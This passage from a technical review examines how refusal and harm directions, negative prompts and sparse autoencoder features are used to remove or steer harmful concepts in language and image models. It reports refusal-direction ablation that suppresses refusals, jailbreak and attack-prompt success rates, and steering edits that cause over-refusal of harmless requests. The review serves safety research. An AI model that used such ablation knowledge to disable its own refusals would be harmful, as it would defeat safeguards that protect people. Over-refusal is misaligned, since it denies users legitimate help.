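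If the harm direction accounts for a third of the change in refusal, about two thirds came from something the experiment did not identify. Some of that could be wording or topic, in which case the refusal decision would also depend on other proxies for harm.

The difference between judgment and refusal is also less certain than the table suggests. In a related comparison on the same pairs, Reblitz-Richardson estimated it at 0.21, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.39. Settling it would take about 140 pairs. The experiment measured movement along the refusal direction rather than actual refusals, which were too rare to study this way. OLMo refused only about 17% of the most serious requests in a test that gradually made the intent more harmful.

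In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, moral directions at layer 12 reproduced 0.85 of the change in refusal and 0.79 of the change in judgment, while the harm direction alone reproduced 0.59. Refusal in this model seems to depend on much broader moral content. The corresponding shares for OLMo at the same layer were 0.43 and 0.53, so its refusal signal was less tied to moral content than Llama's. However, the figure of three quarters outside the moral subspace depends on the layer. A Qwen model fell in between, but 19 pairs were too few to classify it.

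Reblitz-Richardson treats OLMo as the only model with a full causal test and uses the others to check whether its result generalises. Llama's result suggests that OLMo's doesn't generalise to all models. The models differ in size, training data and training method, so we can't tell from the comparison which of these matters.

The difference between models affects how much damage ablation does. Over-removal occurred in Llama, the model whose refusals drew on broad moral content. When Reblitz-Richardson ablated Llama's refusal direction, its accuracy on 48 moral questions fell from 75% to 60%, or seven more wrong answers. Ablating random directions of the same size left accuracy at about 75%. A half-strength edit still produced four more wrong answers, even though it did not lower the refusal rate. OLMo's and Qwen's accuracy stayed within the range that random directions produced.

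In OLMo, ablating the refusal direction could even increase refusals. In another test, Reblitz-Richardson ablated it at a single layer, and refusals rose from 62 to 78 out of 100 harmful requests. The model refused 33 requests that it had previously answered and answered 17 that it had previously refused. Ablating random directions changed none of these decisions. One possible explanation is that zero was the wrong reference point. If the requests' values along the direction lay on both sides of zero, setting them all to zero would raise some and lower others. Other forms of ablation had a different effect on the same model, so a direction's name and angle are not enough to predict what removing it will do.

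Training checkpoints also suggest that the refusal direction represents more than harm. Reblitz-Richardson computed the same contrast between harmful and harmless requests before and after OLMo's post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The two directions had a cosine of only 0.155. The moral directions changed much less, with a cosine of about 0.76. The prompts were just as harmful both times, so much of the later direction probably comes from how post-training taught the model to respond to them. However, the comparison used a template token that has little meaning to a model without chat training, so the earlier model may have represented harm mostly at other tokens.

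### More refusals without better judgment

Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* covers 11 kinds of refusal in models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Some concern safety, such as refusing to write hate speech or help with a crime. Others concern the model's limitations, such as refusing to transcribe a recording it cannot hear or to answer a question that lacks the necessary information. One kind is over-refusal of harmless prompts.

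For each kind of refusal, the researchers computed a difference-in-means direction from 32 prompts that should lead to a refusal and 32 harmless ones. The cosines between directions for different kinds were typically 0.4 to 0.6, but they varied widely. In Gemma, the directions for hate speech and help with crimes had a cosine of 0.92, while those for over-refusal and incomplete requests had a cosine of −0.06. Repeated estimates for the same kind of refusal had average cosines above 0.95, so small samples don't explain the differences. The directions formed two broad groups, one for safety and content rules and one for limitations and unclear requests.

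Despite these differences, adding any of the directions had much the same effect. The researchers tested this on 200 requests, 50 from each of the four groups that Zhao and colleagues used. At the highest strength, Gemma refused at least 92% of the requests that it should refuse and at least 93% of the harmless ones, whichever of the 11 directions they added. Its overall accuracy was close to the 50% that a model would score by refusing everything. Llama and Qwen behaved similarly, except that the direction from incomplete requests had a weaker effect.

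The results at lower strengths are worse for the idea that adding a refusal direction improves safety. These are the results for four of Gemma's directions, where α is the steering strength:

| Direction added | Refusals at α = 10 (harmful / harmless) | α = 30 | α = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 95% / 25% | 97% / 59% | 100% / 99% |
| Hate speech | 94% / 22% | 98% / 65% | 100% / 100% |
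| Unsupported tasks | 89% / 22% | 91% / 38% | 95% / 69% |
| Incomplete requests | 94% / 20% | 92% / 38% | 94% / 47% |

Raising the steering strength along the general safety direction from α = 10 to α = 30 increased refusals of harmful requests by 2 percentage points and refusals of harmless requests by 34. Steering along the directions for limitations and unclear requests increased over-refusal more slowly, but it also mainly added refusals of harmless requests. By design, the unsteered model should refuse half of each set, which is hard to reconcile with the low over-refusal at α = 10. The changes between strengths are therefore more informative than a comparison with the unsteered model.

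Adding a constant along r would tend to make a model refuse more harmless requests even if r were the correct direction. Suppose that a model refuses when an activation's value along r exceeds 4, and that harmless requests have values from 1 to 4.5 and harmful ones from 3.5 to 6. Adding 1 to every value has the same effect as lowering the threshold to 3. The model then refuses the remaining harmful requests, but it also refuses harmless requests with values between 3 and 4. The gap between any two requests stays the same, so the edit can't help later layers tell them apart by this value.

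This also applies to the harmfulness direction. Zhao and colleagues found that adding it to every request makes the model treat harmless requests as harmful. A better direction may change why the model refuses, but an edit can improve the model's judgment only if it affects harmful and harmless requests differently.

In Gemma, the choice of direction affected the reason the model gave for refusing. When the researchers added the direction from unsupported tasks and asked about stealing money from an old lady, the model said it was a text-based AI without a body. In the researchers' classification, every refusal under this direction cited such limitations, while every refusal under the general safety direction cited safety or ethics. The effect was less consistent in Llama. A steered model's explanation is therefore poor evidence of how it judged the request, because the added direction can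 determine the explanation.

Ablation separated the kinds of refusal more clearly. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* ablated a direction estimated from safety refusals and tested 47 requests of each kind, all of which Gemma had originally refused. Refusals of requests about hate speech, crime and inappropriate topics fell to zero. For the four kinds that concern limitations or unclear requests, 34% to 45% of refusals remained in Gemma. Across the three models, the paper reports that roughly 30% to 50% remained, though a few results were lower. Because the requests were selected using Gemma's refusals, the figures for Llama and Qwen do not measure a change from those models' own starting points.

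The remaining refusals show that the safety direction, which came from safety refusals, does not control every kind of refusal. But in Gemma, the same ablation removed 55% to 66% of the refusals that concerned limitations or unclear requests. Such refusals can be correct for reasons unrelated to harm, as when a user asks for a transcript of a recording that the model can't hear.

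## One direction or prompt for a concept with many parts

"Harmful" covers many kinds of request, including fraud, hate speech and help with weapons, and a model may represent them along different directions. A researcher who pools examples of all of them gets one average direction, which can miss part of every kind of harm and also remove harmless content that resembles some of them. Cleaner labels or more examples would not fix this *coverage error*, because no single direction matches every part of the concept.

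### The average of two parts

Suppose harm has only two parts, fraud and weapons, which lie along perpendicular directions. An activation is the amount of fraud followed by the amount of weapons, so a fraud request is (1, 0), a weapons request is (0, 1) and the average harmless request is (0, 0). If the harmful examples contain equal numbers of each kind, the difference in means is (0.5, 0.5). Scaled to length one, the proxy direction is r = (0.71, 0.71), which has a cosine of 0.71 with each part. Ablating it gives:

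(1, 0) → (0.5, −0.5)

(0, 1) → (−0.5, 0.5)

Both results have a squared length of 0.5, so half of each part remains. The average harmful request is now at (0, 0), the same as the average harmless one. A linear probe for harm in general, trained on the pooled examples, could therefore do no better than a constant guess, and the removal would look complete. A probe trained only on fraud and harmless requests would still detect a difference.

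Ablating the same direction can also remove too much. A question about the plot of a crime novel might touch on both fraud and weapons and sit at (0.5, 0.5). Ablation moves it to (0, 0), removing everything it had in this plane, while the real fraud request keeps half its squared length. The two requests have the same component along r, so a filter using that component could not tell them apart.

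The average direction also depends on the mix of examples. If nine in ten harmful examples concern fraud and the rest concern weapons, it points almost entirely toward fraud. Ablating it leaves about 1% of the fraud component's squared length and 99% of the weapons component's.

Coverage error is smaller when the parts resemble each other. For k equally common parts of equal length, where every pair has a cosine of ρ, the surviving share of each part is:

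(1 − ρ)(k − 1)/k

If a concept had seven perpendicular parts, removing their average direction would leave 86% of each part. If the parts had pairwise cosines of 0.9, less than 9% of each would remain. If kinds of harm were only about as similar as the 11 kinds of refusal, with a typical cosine of 0.5, nearly half would remain. Whether one direction is good enough depends on how similar the directions for different harms are.

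### Fifty-five kinds of harm

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a separate linear probe for each of 55 harmful subconcepts, such as employment scams and racial hate. They trained each probe on ten harmful prompts for its subconcept and ten harmless prompts from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Most of their experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and the outputs of its attention layers. The probes averaged 90% accuracy on held-out data.

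The researchers then counted how many perpendicular directions they needed to account for 95% of the combined squared length of the 55 weight vectors. In every layer but one, one *dominant direction* was enough. The share of squared length along that direction equals the average squared cosine between it and the weight vectors, with longer vectors counting for more, so a share of 95% corresponds to a typical cosine of about 0.97. With that share, ablating the dominant direction would leave about 5% of the probes' squared length. In a Qwen2 model, one direction also dominated but accounted for less of the total.

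This seems to be strong support for a single harmfulness direction. Shah and colleagues tested it by ablating either all 55 directions or only the dominant one at five layers. They measured how many responses to 100 harmful prompts a guard model judged safe, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge:

| Edit | Llama: safe responses | Llama: MMLU | Qwen: safe responses | Qwen: MMLU |
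|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 55% | 92% | 61% |
| All 55 directions ablated | 91% | 51% | 94% | 63% |
| Dominant direction ablated | 91% | 60% | 92% | 62% |

Shah and colleagues interpret the similar results of the two edits as further support for a single direction. But neither edit changed the number of safe responses by more than two in 100, so the results would probably have looked similar even if the dominant direction missed most of the concept. The effect may have been small partly because the edits changed only the attention outputs of five layers and left everything else in the residual stream intact.

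Steering had a much larger effect. Subtracting enough of the dominant direction made all of Llama's responses to the 100 prompts safe, with a minor loss of MMLU accuracy. Steering also reduced the success rate of AutoDAN, an attack that improves a jailbreak prompt over many rounds, from 94% to 50% in Llama, but in Qwen the attack succeeded every time with or without steering. MMLU accuracy is also a poor measure of over-refusal, because a model could refuse the question about killing a Python process and still answer multiple-choice questions correctly.

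Other results are evidence against a single direction. After Shah and colleagues ablated each probe's own direction, newly trained probes still reached an average accuracy of 87%. So even one subconcept, such as employment scams, can be detected along more than one direction. The new probes' weight vectors were also similar to each other, which suggests that many kinds of harm share at least one further direction.

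The original probes may also be similar for reasons unrelated to harm. For some of the probes, the researchers listed the ten words from a large set of text that activated them most strongly. The lists for weapons and data theft, taken from different layers, had nine words in common, including "the", "spokesman" and "Halifax". These words seem more typical of news reports than of either kind of harm. Some probes also reacted to harmless uses of alarming words, such as a weather report's "threat" of thunderstorms.

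Grouping the weight vectors by similarity reproduced the dataset's broader categories of harm no better than chance. With only ten prompts per subconcept, the probes may have been too imprecise to show how kinds of harm differ. Their combined predictions were also much less accurate on new datasets of harmful requests and school maths problems, averaging 65% across layers. The low rank is therefore good evidence that these 55 probes learned much the same thing, but weaker evidence that Llama represents all harm along one direction.

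### Seven kinds of harm during training

In *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, Maruyama and Pace used far more examples and found clearer differences between kinds of harm. They computed difference-in-means directions for seven categories at 39 points in the training of OLMo-3-7B, using 1,000 harmful prompts per category and harmless prompts from Alpaca. They also computed a general harm direction from a balanced mix of all seven categories.

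The category directions had a common component throughout training but never merged. Those for violence, non-violent crime, financial crime, and drugs and weapons formed a fairly tight group close to the general direction. Discrimination and hate speech were further from it, and privacy violations were furthest. The general direction should therefore cover violence much better than privacy violations, even though each category contributed equally to it. Privacy and hate speech moved somewhat closer to it when the model first learned to follow instructions, but the gap remained in the final model.

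Some of this structure was already present at the first checkpoint, before the model had learned anything, so it must come partly from the wording of the prompts. At that point, directions ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones with scores of around 0.9 (chance is 0.5). When Maruyama and Pace had a language model reword the test prompts, early scores for some categories fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. The scores for violence and privacy stayed nearly perfect even at the first checkpoint, which suggests that the rewording left other superficial clues in place.

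A stricter test compared harmful prompts with harmless versions that had the same sentence structure. The untrained model scored near chance on this test, and scores mostly rose during training. The directions from later in training therefore contain some information about harm. But the distance between privacy and the other categories could still reflect how people wrote the privacy prompts.

The similarities between categories are also hard to interpret, because both studies compared every kind of harm with harmless prompts from Alpaca. Each direction is computed by subtracting the Alpaca average, so anything unusual about those prompts affects every direction. Suppose each harmful category and the Alpaca prompts differ from ordinary text by equal amounts, each along its own perpendicular direction. Any two category directions would then have a cosine of 0.5, even though the harms had nothing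 in common.

Steering with a single direction can increase refusals, but the effect is not limited to harmful prompts. Maruyama and Pace steered the final model on a set of prompts, half harmful and half harmless. Without steering, the model refused about 31% of them. Adding harm directions from later checkpoints greatly increased refusals, sometimes to nearly all prompts, which must include most of the harmless ones. Subtracting these directions reduced refusals only modestly.

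Shah and colleagues had instead made Llama's responses safer by subtracting their dominant direction. The two results need not conflict, because the calculation that produces a dominant direction doesn't determine which end of that direction means "more harmful".

### Removing content by naming it

In image generators, the proxy for a harmful concept is often a written phrase. Generators such as Stable Diffusion start with random noise and remove it gradually, often over about 50 steps. At each step, a network predicts the noise in the current image, once with the user's prompt and once without. The difference between the two predictions gives the direction in which the prompt pushes the image, and the generator usually amplifies this difference.

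A *negative prompt* names the content to avoid. The network makes another prediction, this time using the negative prompt, and subtracts the prediction it made without any prompt. The result is a proxy direction for the unwanted content, and the generator pushes the image the other way:

ε′ = ε(x, prompt) − λ[ε(x, negative prompt) − ε(x)]

Here ε is the predicted noise and λ sets the strength. The generator removes the noise ε′ instead of the original prediction, then repeats the calculation on the slightly clearer image. Unlike a fixed steering vector, the direction changes as the image develops, but the phrase still determines which concept that direction represents.

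Another approach edits the prompt's embedding, the list of vectors that represent the text to the generator. Safree finds the subspace spanned by the embeddings of several phrases that name unwanted content, then removes the components of the prompt's harmful tokens that lie in that subspace. This ablates several directions instead of one, so it can cover more of a concept than a single phrase can, but only the parts that the chosen phrases name.

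Studies of both approaches usually report two measures of fidelity. The *CLIP score* measures how well images match their captions, so higher is better. The *Fréchet Inception Distance* (FID), for which lower is better, measures how much the edited model's images differ as a group from a reference set, in these studies usually the original model's images for harmless captions.

### Which parts a phrase covers

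Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal Guidance*, tested negative prompts for violence and nudity on attack prompts designed to produce one or the other. The percentages below are the shares of attacks that succeeded, and each range covers three sets of attacks:

| Negative prompt | Violent images | Images with nudity | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96–99% | 66–95% | 31.10 | – |
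| Violence | 25–30% | 59–94% | 30.84 | 37.63 |
| Nudity | 87–91% | 3–16% | 30.85 | 36.05 |
| Both, each with its own direction | 22–26% | 5–21% | 30.66 | 43.15 |

The violence prompt and the nudity prompt each had little effect on the other's concept. In this respect the two concepts behave much like the perpendicular parts in the earlier example. Using both prompts covered both concepts, but fidelity was worse than with either alone.

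A phrase can also miss parts of the concept it names. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, give examples in which Safree and another method, TRCE, suppress bloodshed but leave gunfights and riots. They therefore represent a broad concept with 16 *prototypes*. To find these, they generate images from 400 prompts with the concept and from matching prompts without it. They convert the images into embeddings, subtract the embeddings without the concept from those with it, and sort the differences into 16 clusters. The centre of each cluster becomes a learned negative prompt. When a user enters a prompt, the generator uses only the closest prototype, provided it is similar enough to the prompt.

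On 4,703 prompts covering seven kinds of harm, this method reduced the share of images that an automatic detector flagged from 35.6% to 5.2%. Safree reduced it to 8.8% and TRCE to 5.7%. The small advantage over TRCE suggests that prototypes are not the only way to cover a broad concept. In a separate comparison, this method's FID was 45.1, between Safree's 36.3 and TRCE's 48.7.

Cai and colleagues also varied the number of prototypes, which tests more directly whether coverage matters. Increasing it from one to 16 removed more sexual and shocking content but also lowered the CLIP score. With 32, the CLIP score recovered and removal stayed strong. For narrow concepts they needed far fewer prototypes, one for an artist's style and two for a cartoon character.

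More prototypes can also cover more harmless content. Cai and colleagues interpreted each prototype by finding the words closest to it. Five of the 16 prototypes for illegal activity concerned graffiti and related imagery, with words such as "mural" and "streetart". The researchers attribute this to image captions in the training data that often associate graffiti with vandalism. Three prototypes for hate matched patriotic words and national sports teams, and one for violence matched stadiums and cheerleaders. Someone who asks for a picture of a mural or a football match could therefore get a worse image. A general set of harmless captions may contain too few such requests for the FID to reflect the loss in quality.

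### Wording and strength

The choice of words can matter even for a fairly specific concept. Choi and colleagues selected seven terms for nudity by measuring how strongly each was present in images from two sets of attacks. When they replaced Safree's original terms with these, the success rate of one set of attacks fell from 52.9% to 42.3%. With eight terms suggested by the language model Grok, it fell to 38.4%.

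The results for their own method, Concept Removal Guidance, also depended on the terms:

| Set of attacks | Successful attacks with the selected terms | With Grok's terms |
|---|---|---|
| P4D, used to select the terms | 2.6% | 5.3% |
| MMA-Diffusion, used to select the terms | 16.4% | 27.1% |
| UnlearnDiff, not used to select them | 5.9% | 4.9% |

The selected terms did better only on the attacks that had helped to select them. The differences in the first and last rows are small, but the results suggest that the terms partly fit the test data. The results with Grok's list are probably a better guide to how the method would perform on new attacks. With that list, the method still did much better than an ordinary negative prompt containing the same terms, which let through 33.1% of the P4D attacks.

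That improvement comes from changing the strength of the push at each step while keeping the same kind of direction. An ordinary negative prompt uses the same λ throughout, which can distort images that never contained the unwanted content and still be too weak against an attack. Concept Removal Guidance estimates how much of the named content is present by comparing the noise predictions. It changes nothing if the estimate is below a threshold, and otherwise pushes in proportion to the excess. With the selected terms, its FID was 36.05, compared with 51.74 for an ordinary negative prompt.

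Lowering the threshold from 45 to zero reduced the success rate of MMA-Diffusion attacks from 21.4% to 7.9%, but worsened the FID from 31.16 to 52.05. The estimate measures only the presence of whatever the user named. Choi and colleagues warn that it is a surrogate signal and does not establish whether an image is harmful.

### Treating a concept as a family

The cleanest test of coverage error in images compares the same method with and without averaging. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026) divides each harmful concept into families, such as blood and weapons for violence, each with its own keywords, example images and safe alternatives. Once the developing image starts to move towards the harmful concept, the method uses the network's attention to find which regions match which family. It then pushes each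 region away from that family and towards the family's safe alternative.

Kil and colleagues compared steering by family with averaging all the families of a concept into one embedding, using 60 prompts for each of seven kinds of harm. A vision-language model judged each image, and the safety rate was the share it labelled safe or only partly unsafe. The average safety rate was 35.0% for the unedited generator, 67.6% with averaging and 73.6% with steering by family. The 6.0-point gain from steering by family over averaging amounts to about 25 of 420 images. It was largest for self-harm (11.6 points) and illegal activity (10.0 points), and there was no gain for sexual content, where both methods scored 98.3%. Averaging therefore lost some coverage but kept most of the improvement over the unedited generator.

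Steering too often did more damage than averaging. When Kil and colleagues removed the test for when to intervene and steered at every step, the average safety rate fell to 63.8%, and the CLIP score fell from 0.255 to 0.240 (on a scale 100 times smaller than Choi and colleagues'). Stronger steering can lower the safety rate because the judge gives a separate label to images that no longer show anything relevant to the prompt, and these do not count as safe.

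A similar problem may arise when one edit has to cover many concepts. When all seven kinds of harm were removed at once, Safree's average safety rate fell from 54.5% to 41.9%, largely because more images became irrelevant to their prompts. The family method assigns each region of the image to only one family, and its rate fell by half a point, to 73.1%. However, it takes about five times as long per image as the unedited generator.

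Detectors that look only for unsafe content can miss ruined images. On one set of 79 nudity attacks, the RECE method produced no fully unsafe images, but 45.6% of its images were no longer relevant to the prompt. Cai and colleagues and Choi and colleagues both used such detectors for their main safety results, so some of the images they counted as safe may have been ruined. Their FID scores would not reveal this if the damage occurred only on attack prompts. The vision-language judge is also imperfect. It agreed with human raters on 82.6% of images overall, but only 70% for harassment.

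## Sparse autoencoder features as stand-ins for a concept

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces thousands of unnamed features, and a person or a language model then chooses a phrase to describe each one, whereas a negative prompt starts with the phrase. A researcher who wants to suppress hazardous biology or strengthen refusals can look for a feature with a suitable label, without training a probe or collecting contrasting prompts. This avoids the confounds of a hand-made contrast, but the label may be wrong, and even a correctly labelled feature may cover only part of the concept.

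### What a label describes and what an edit changes

An SAE's encoder turns an activation h into feature values a, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation ĥ from them. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for SAEs, give the quantity that training minimises in the standard design:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ aᵢ

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises large feature values, which keeps most of them at zero. λ sets the balance between the two. Neither term refers to a concept or to what later layers do with the activation, so training favours features that help reconstruct activations while keeping most feature values at zero, whether or not those features match anything people have a name for.

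The texts that give a feature its label show what the encoder responds to, but an edit acts through the decoder. Suppose a researcher clamps feature i to a value c and keeps the part of h that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Everything else cancels, which leaves:

h′ = h + (c − aᵢ)dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction the feature writes to. The label describes when aᵢ is large, but the effect of the edit depends on dᵢ and on how later layers process it. The label is therefore only a hypothesis about what the edit will do, and we can test it only by making the edit.

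Clamping a feature to zero subtracts aᵢdᵢ, the amount the encoder attributed to the feature, whereas ordinary ablation subtracts the activation's whole component along dᵢ. If the encoder fails to respond to the concept, aᵢ is zero and clamping changes nothing, however well dᵢ matches the concept's direction.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports this failure in a setting where the true features were known. In a low-quality SAE, 17 of the 22 features matched to a true feature never activated when that true feature appeared alone. One of them had a cosine of 0.92 with its true feature, above the study's 0.90 threshold for successful recovery. The failure was rarer in a better SAE but still affected two of 22 features, both with cosines above 0.9999. Closer matches tended to allow more specific edits (correlation 0.66), so geometry is useful evidence but can't replace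 an intervention.

### Split, absorbed and missing features

A concept that has one feature in a small SAE may split into several narrower ones in a larger SAE, which is called *feature splitting*. For example, a feature for words beginning with L can split into one for capital L and one for lowercase l. In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) measured how splitting affects attempts to make text less toxic. They steered the language model Gemma 2 2B away from the most effective toxicity feature in each of two SAEs, one with about 16,000 features and one with about 65,000. With the larger SAE, the output was on average 0.062 more toxic on a scale from 0 to 1. Steering away from the sum of the larger SAE's toxicity features reduced the gap to 0.01. This resembles the coverage error of an average harm direction, except that here the single direction is too narrow.

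In *feature absorption*, a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. Karvonen and colleagues describe a "starts with S" feature that might be active on 95% of words beginning with S and fail on an arbitrary 5%. Absorption happens because it lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" along s and the meaning of "snake" along k, where s and k are perpendicular and have length one. The word "snake" then produces s + k. Two separate features reconstruct this with values of 1 each, for a penalty of 2λ. A single "snake" feature pointing along (s + k)/√2 reconstructs it equally well with a value of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. The solution with the lower penalty leaves the "starts with S" feature inactive on "snake".

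The same could happen to a fraud feature if the SAE also learned a feature for phishing. Phishing requests would contain the fraud direction, but the phishing feature would account for it. The fraud feature would stay inactive, so clamping it to zero would have no effect on those requests. A researcher who read only texts that activated the fraud feature would find consistent examples of fraud and no sign that the feature misses phishing.

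An SAE may also have no good feature for a concept that is rare in its training data. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested this in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, using the refusal direction of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chatbot. They trained two SAEs on the same layer with the same settings, each with 32,768 features and 400 million tokens of data. One used the Pile, a large collection that includes web text, and the other used conversations between people and chatbots.

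The researchers computed the refusal direction from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions and tried to rebuild it from each SAE's features. A single feature from the SAE trained on chat data rebuilt it better than 32 features from the SAE trained on the Pile. Removing that single feature's direction from the model suppressed refusals of 100 harmful instructions slightly better than removing the refusal direction itself, and much better than removing the direction of the closest Pile feature. The SAE's training data mattered more than which model it was trained on. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on chat data still rebuilt the direction better than the SAE trained on the chat model's activations on the Pile.

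The two closest features seem to represent different things. The chat feature was active mostly on the template tokens after a harmful request, just before a refusal. The Pile feature was often active on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", and Kissane and colleagues interpret it as a broader feature for references to harm. Zhao and colleagues found a similar separation between harmfulness and refusal at different tokens. Someone looking for a "harm" feature could pick either one. Removing the chat feature would mostly affect refusals. Amplifying the Pile feature could change the answer to a harmless history question about terrorism.

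The experiment used the refusal direction as its standard, so the chat-trained SAE is better at representing refusal but not necessarily harm. The experiment covered one small model, with one SAE per dataset, and the researchers did not measure side effects on general ability.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compares SAEs that differ only in the random seed that sets their initial weights. In an SAE with 131,000 features, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features also appeared with another seed. Features depended on the seed in three language models. SAEs that keep only a fixed number of the most active features depended more on the seed than the standard design did.

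Features that differ between seeds aren't necessarily wrong, since there may be several good ways to divide the same activations. But an SAE gives only one possible list of the concepts a model uses. If a researcher finds no feature for a kind of harm, training with another seed might produce one. Another seed might also split a feature that seems exactly right, or combine it with something else.

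### Detecting an input and changing the output

A feature can have an accurate label and still be of little use for steering. Arad and colleagues measure a feature's input and output roles separately. Both measures use the words that the feature's decoder direction would promote if the model converted it directly into output. The *input score* is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are among those words. The *output score* measures how likely those words become when the researchers strongly amplify the feature while the model continues the phrase "In my experience,".

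One Gemma 2 feature was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Turning it up had no useful effect, and eventually the model began repeating "school", as though continuing the phrase "primary school". Another feature, which promoted words for hair, had an output score of 0.81 but an input score of zero. When it was turned up, the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Features with high input scores were mostly in early layers, and those with high output scores were mostly in late ones.

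Choosing features by their output score makes steering work better. Arad and colleagues tested this on concepts from AxBench. Discarding features with output scores below 0.1 raised the steering score from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, and from 0.39 to 0.47 at a later layer. The paper describes the improvement as two- to threefold, but that comparison uses AxBench's own, lower results for SAEs. The filtered features scored 1.9 and 1.2 times as high as the unfiltered features in the same experiment.

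The output score works best for concepts that have characteristic words, and harmfulness has few. A feature could reliably make the model output "sorry" and "cannot" without affecting whether the model represents a request as harmful.

A feature's effect can also vary with the context. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested this by removing the same active feature in many contexts and recording how the model's scores for the next token changed. With three kinds of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, few features pushed the output in one consistent direction. Features related to facts, such as which country a city is in, more often had effects limited to a few directions. Features involved in operations such as copying mostly had scattered effects, which makes sense because the result of copying depends on the word being copied. A feature's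 label may therefore hold on a handful of test prompts but fail on others.

### Amplifying a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini

The clearest evidence of over-removal with SAE features comes from an attempt to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, safer. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the model's sixth layer. To find candidate features, they used a single prompt asking for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail. Phi-3 refused, and 52 features were active on at least two tokens of the refusal.

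The researchers then clamped each candidate to 12 and measured refusals on 250 prompts from WildGuard, a benchmark of safe and unsafe prompts that includes requests disguised as role-play or hypothetical scenarios. They chose features by the effect of the edit and not by a label, which avoids the problem of features that detect an input but do not change the output. Feature 22373 increased refusals of unsafe prompts most, and feature 20528 came second. These are the results on the full benchmarks, where GSM8K is a set of school maths problems:

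| Edit | Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | Safe WildGuard prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.33% | 6.03% | 68.80% | 82.50% |
| Feature 22373 clamped to 10 | 90.65% | 40.63% | 58.62% | 69.98% |
| Feature 22373 clamped to 12 | 96.02% | 68.36% | 35.98% | 35.56% |
| Feature 20528 clamped to 12 | 79.10% | 19.47% | 57.51% | 76.88% |
| Both clamped to 12 | 98.81% | 90.26% | 25.97% | 8.34% |

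Clamping feature 22373 to 12 made the model refuse nearly all unsafe prompts, but also more than two thirds of the safe ones, and cut its MMLU accuracy almost in half. With both features clamped, MMLU accuracy was about what guessing among four answers would give.

Increasing the clamp on feature 22373 from 10 to 12 raised the refusal rate by about 5 percentage points on unsafe prompts and by 28 points on safe ones. The gap between the two rates is a rough measure of how well the model distinguishes unsafe prompts from safe ones. It was 52 points without an edit, 50 with feature 22373 at 10, and 28 with it at 12. Clamping feature 20528 at 12 widened the gap to 60. The researchers had selected feature 22373 because it produced the most refusals of unsafe prompts, but this criterion favours a feature that makes the model refuse everything. Selecting by the gap would have favoured feature 20528.

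### Separating a poor proxy from a harmful clamp

These results could mean that feature 22373 is a poor proxy for harmfulness, or that clamping any feature to 12 damages the model. Clamping could cause over-refusal even with a perfect feature, because it sets the feature to the same value on every request. Suppose a harmfulness feature has a value of 3 on a harmful request and 0 on a harmless one. Clamping it to 12 adds 9dᵢ on the harmful request and 12dᵢ on the harmless one, so the harmless request is changed more and the feature no longer distinguishes the two. Adding a constant would at least preserve the difference between them.

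But the size of the clamp can't explain all the over-refusal. In the search over 52 features, clamping feature 10128 to 12 led the model to refuse 6% of safe prompts and 57% of unsafe ones, almost the same as with no edit. O'Brien and colleagues gave all the decoder directions the same length, so a clamp of 12 moves the activation by about the same distance for any previously inactive feature. Feature 22373 therefore causes refusals because of its direction.

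The loss of general ability is harder to explain as an effect of refusal. The researchers found no refusals in the steered model's benchmark answers. MMLU accuracy fell in every broad subject area, including mathematics, and the steered model chose answer C far more often than any other. The SAE's reconstruction errors don't explain the loss either. Replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstructions, without steering, lowered MMLU accuracy by only 2.3 points and slightly raised GSM8K accuracy.

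As a control, O'Brien and colleagues amplified feature 216, which makes the model write about Western philosophy. This could lower benchmark accuracy even more than amplifying refusal. In one answer, the model wrote that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. They conclude that the damage comes from feature steering in general rather than from a trade-off between safety and ability.

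The philosophy feature also affected refusals, though it has no obvious connection to them. In the 250-prompt sample, clamping it to 12 raised refusals of safe prompts from about 6% to 30% and lowered refusals of unsafe ones from about 58% to 34%. The classifier may have counted some philosophical digressions as refusals. Either way, a strong push along an unrelated direction can increase measured over-refusal, so some of the increase from feature 22373 could have the same cause.

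But feature 216 is not a neutral control, because constantly bringing up philosophy would interfere with answering maths questions. Random directions of the same length would have better isolated the damage caused by strength alone. The clamp's size can also explain only some of the damage, since at the same clamp value one refusal feature, 22373, reduced GSM8K accuracy by 47 points and the other, 20528, reduced it by less than 6.

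A replication in Llama 3.1 8B separates over-refusal from loss of ability more clearly. Clamping one of the model's refusal features to 1 raised refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts from 59.8% to 67.5%. Refusals of safe prompts rose only from 3.1% to 5.4%, and GSM8K accuracy went up slightly. With a clamp of 3, GSM8K accuracy fell from 78.9% to 7.1%, although the model still answered 84% of safe prompts. Since the direction was the same throughout, this drop is consistent with the stronger edit pushing activations outside their normal range.

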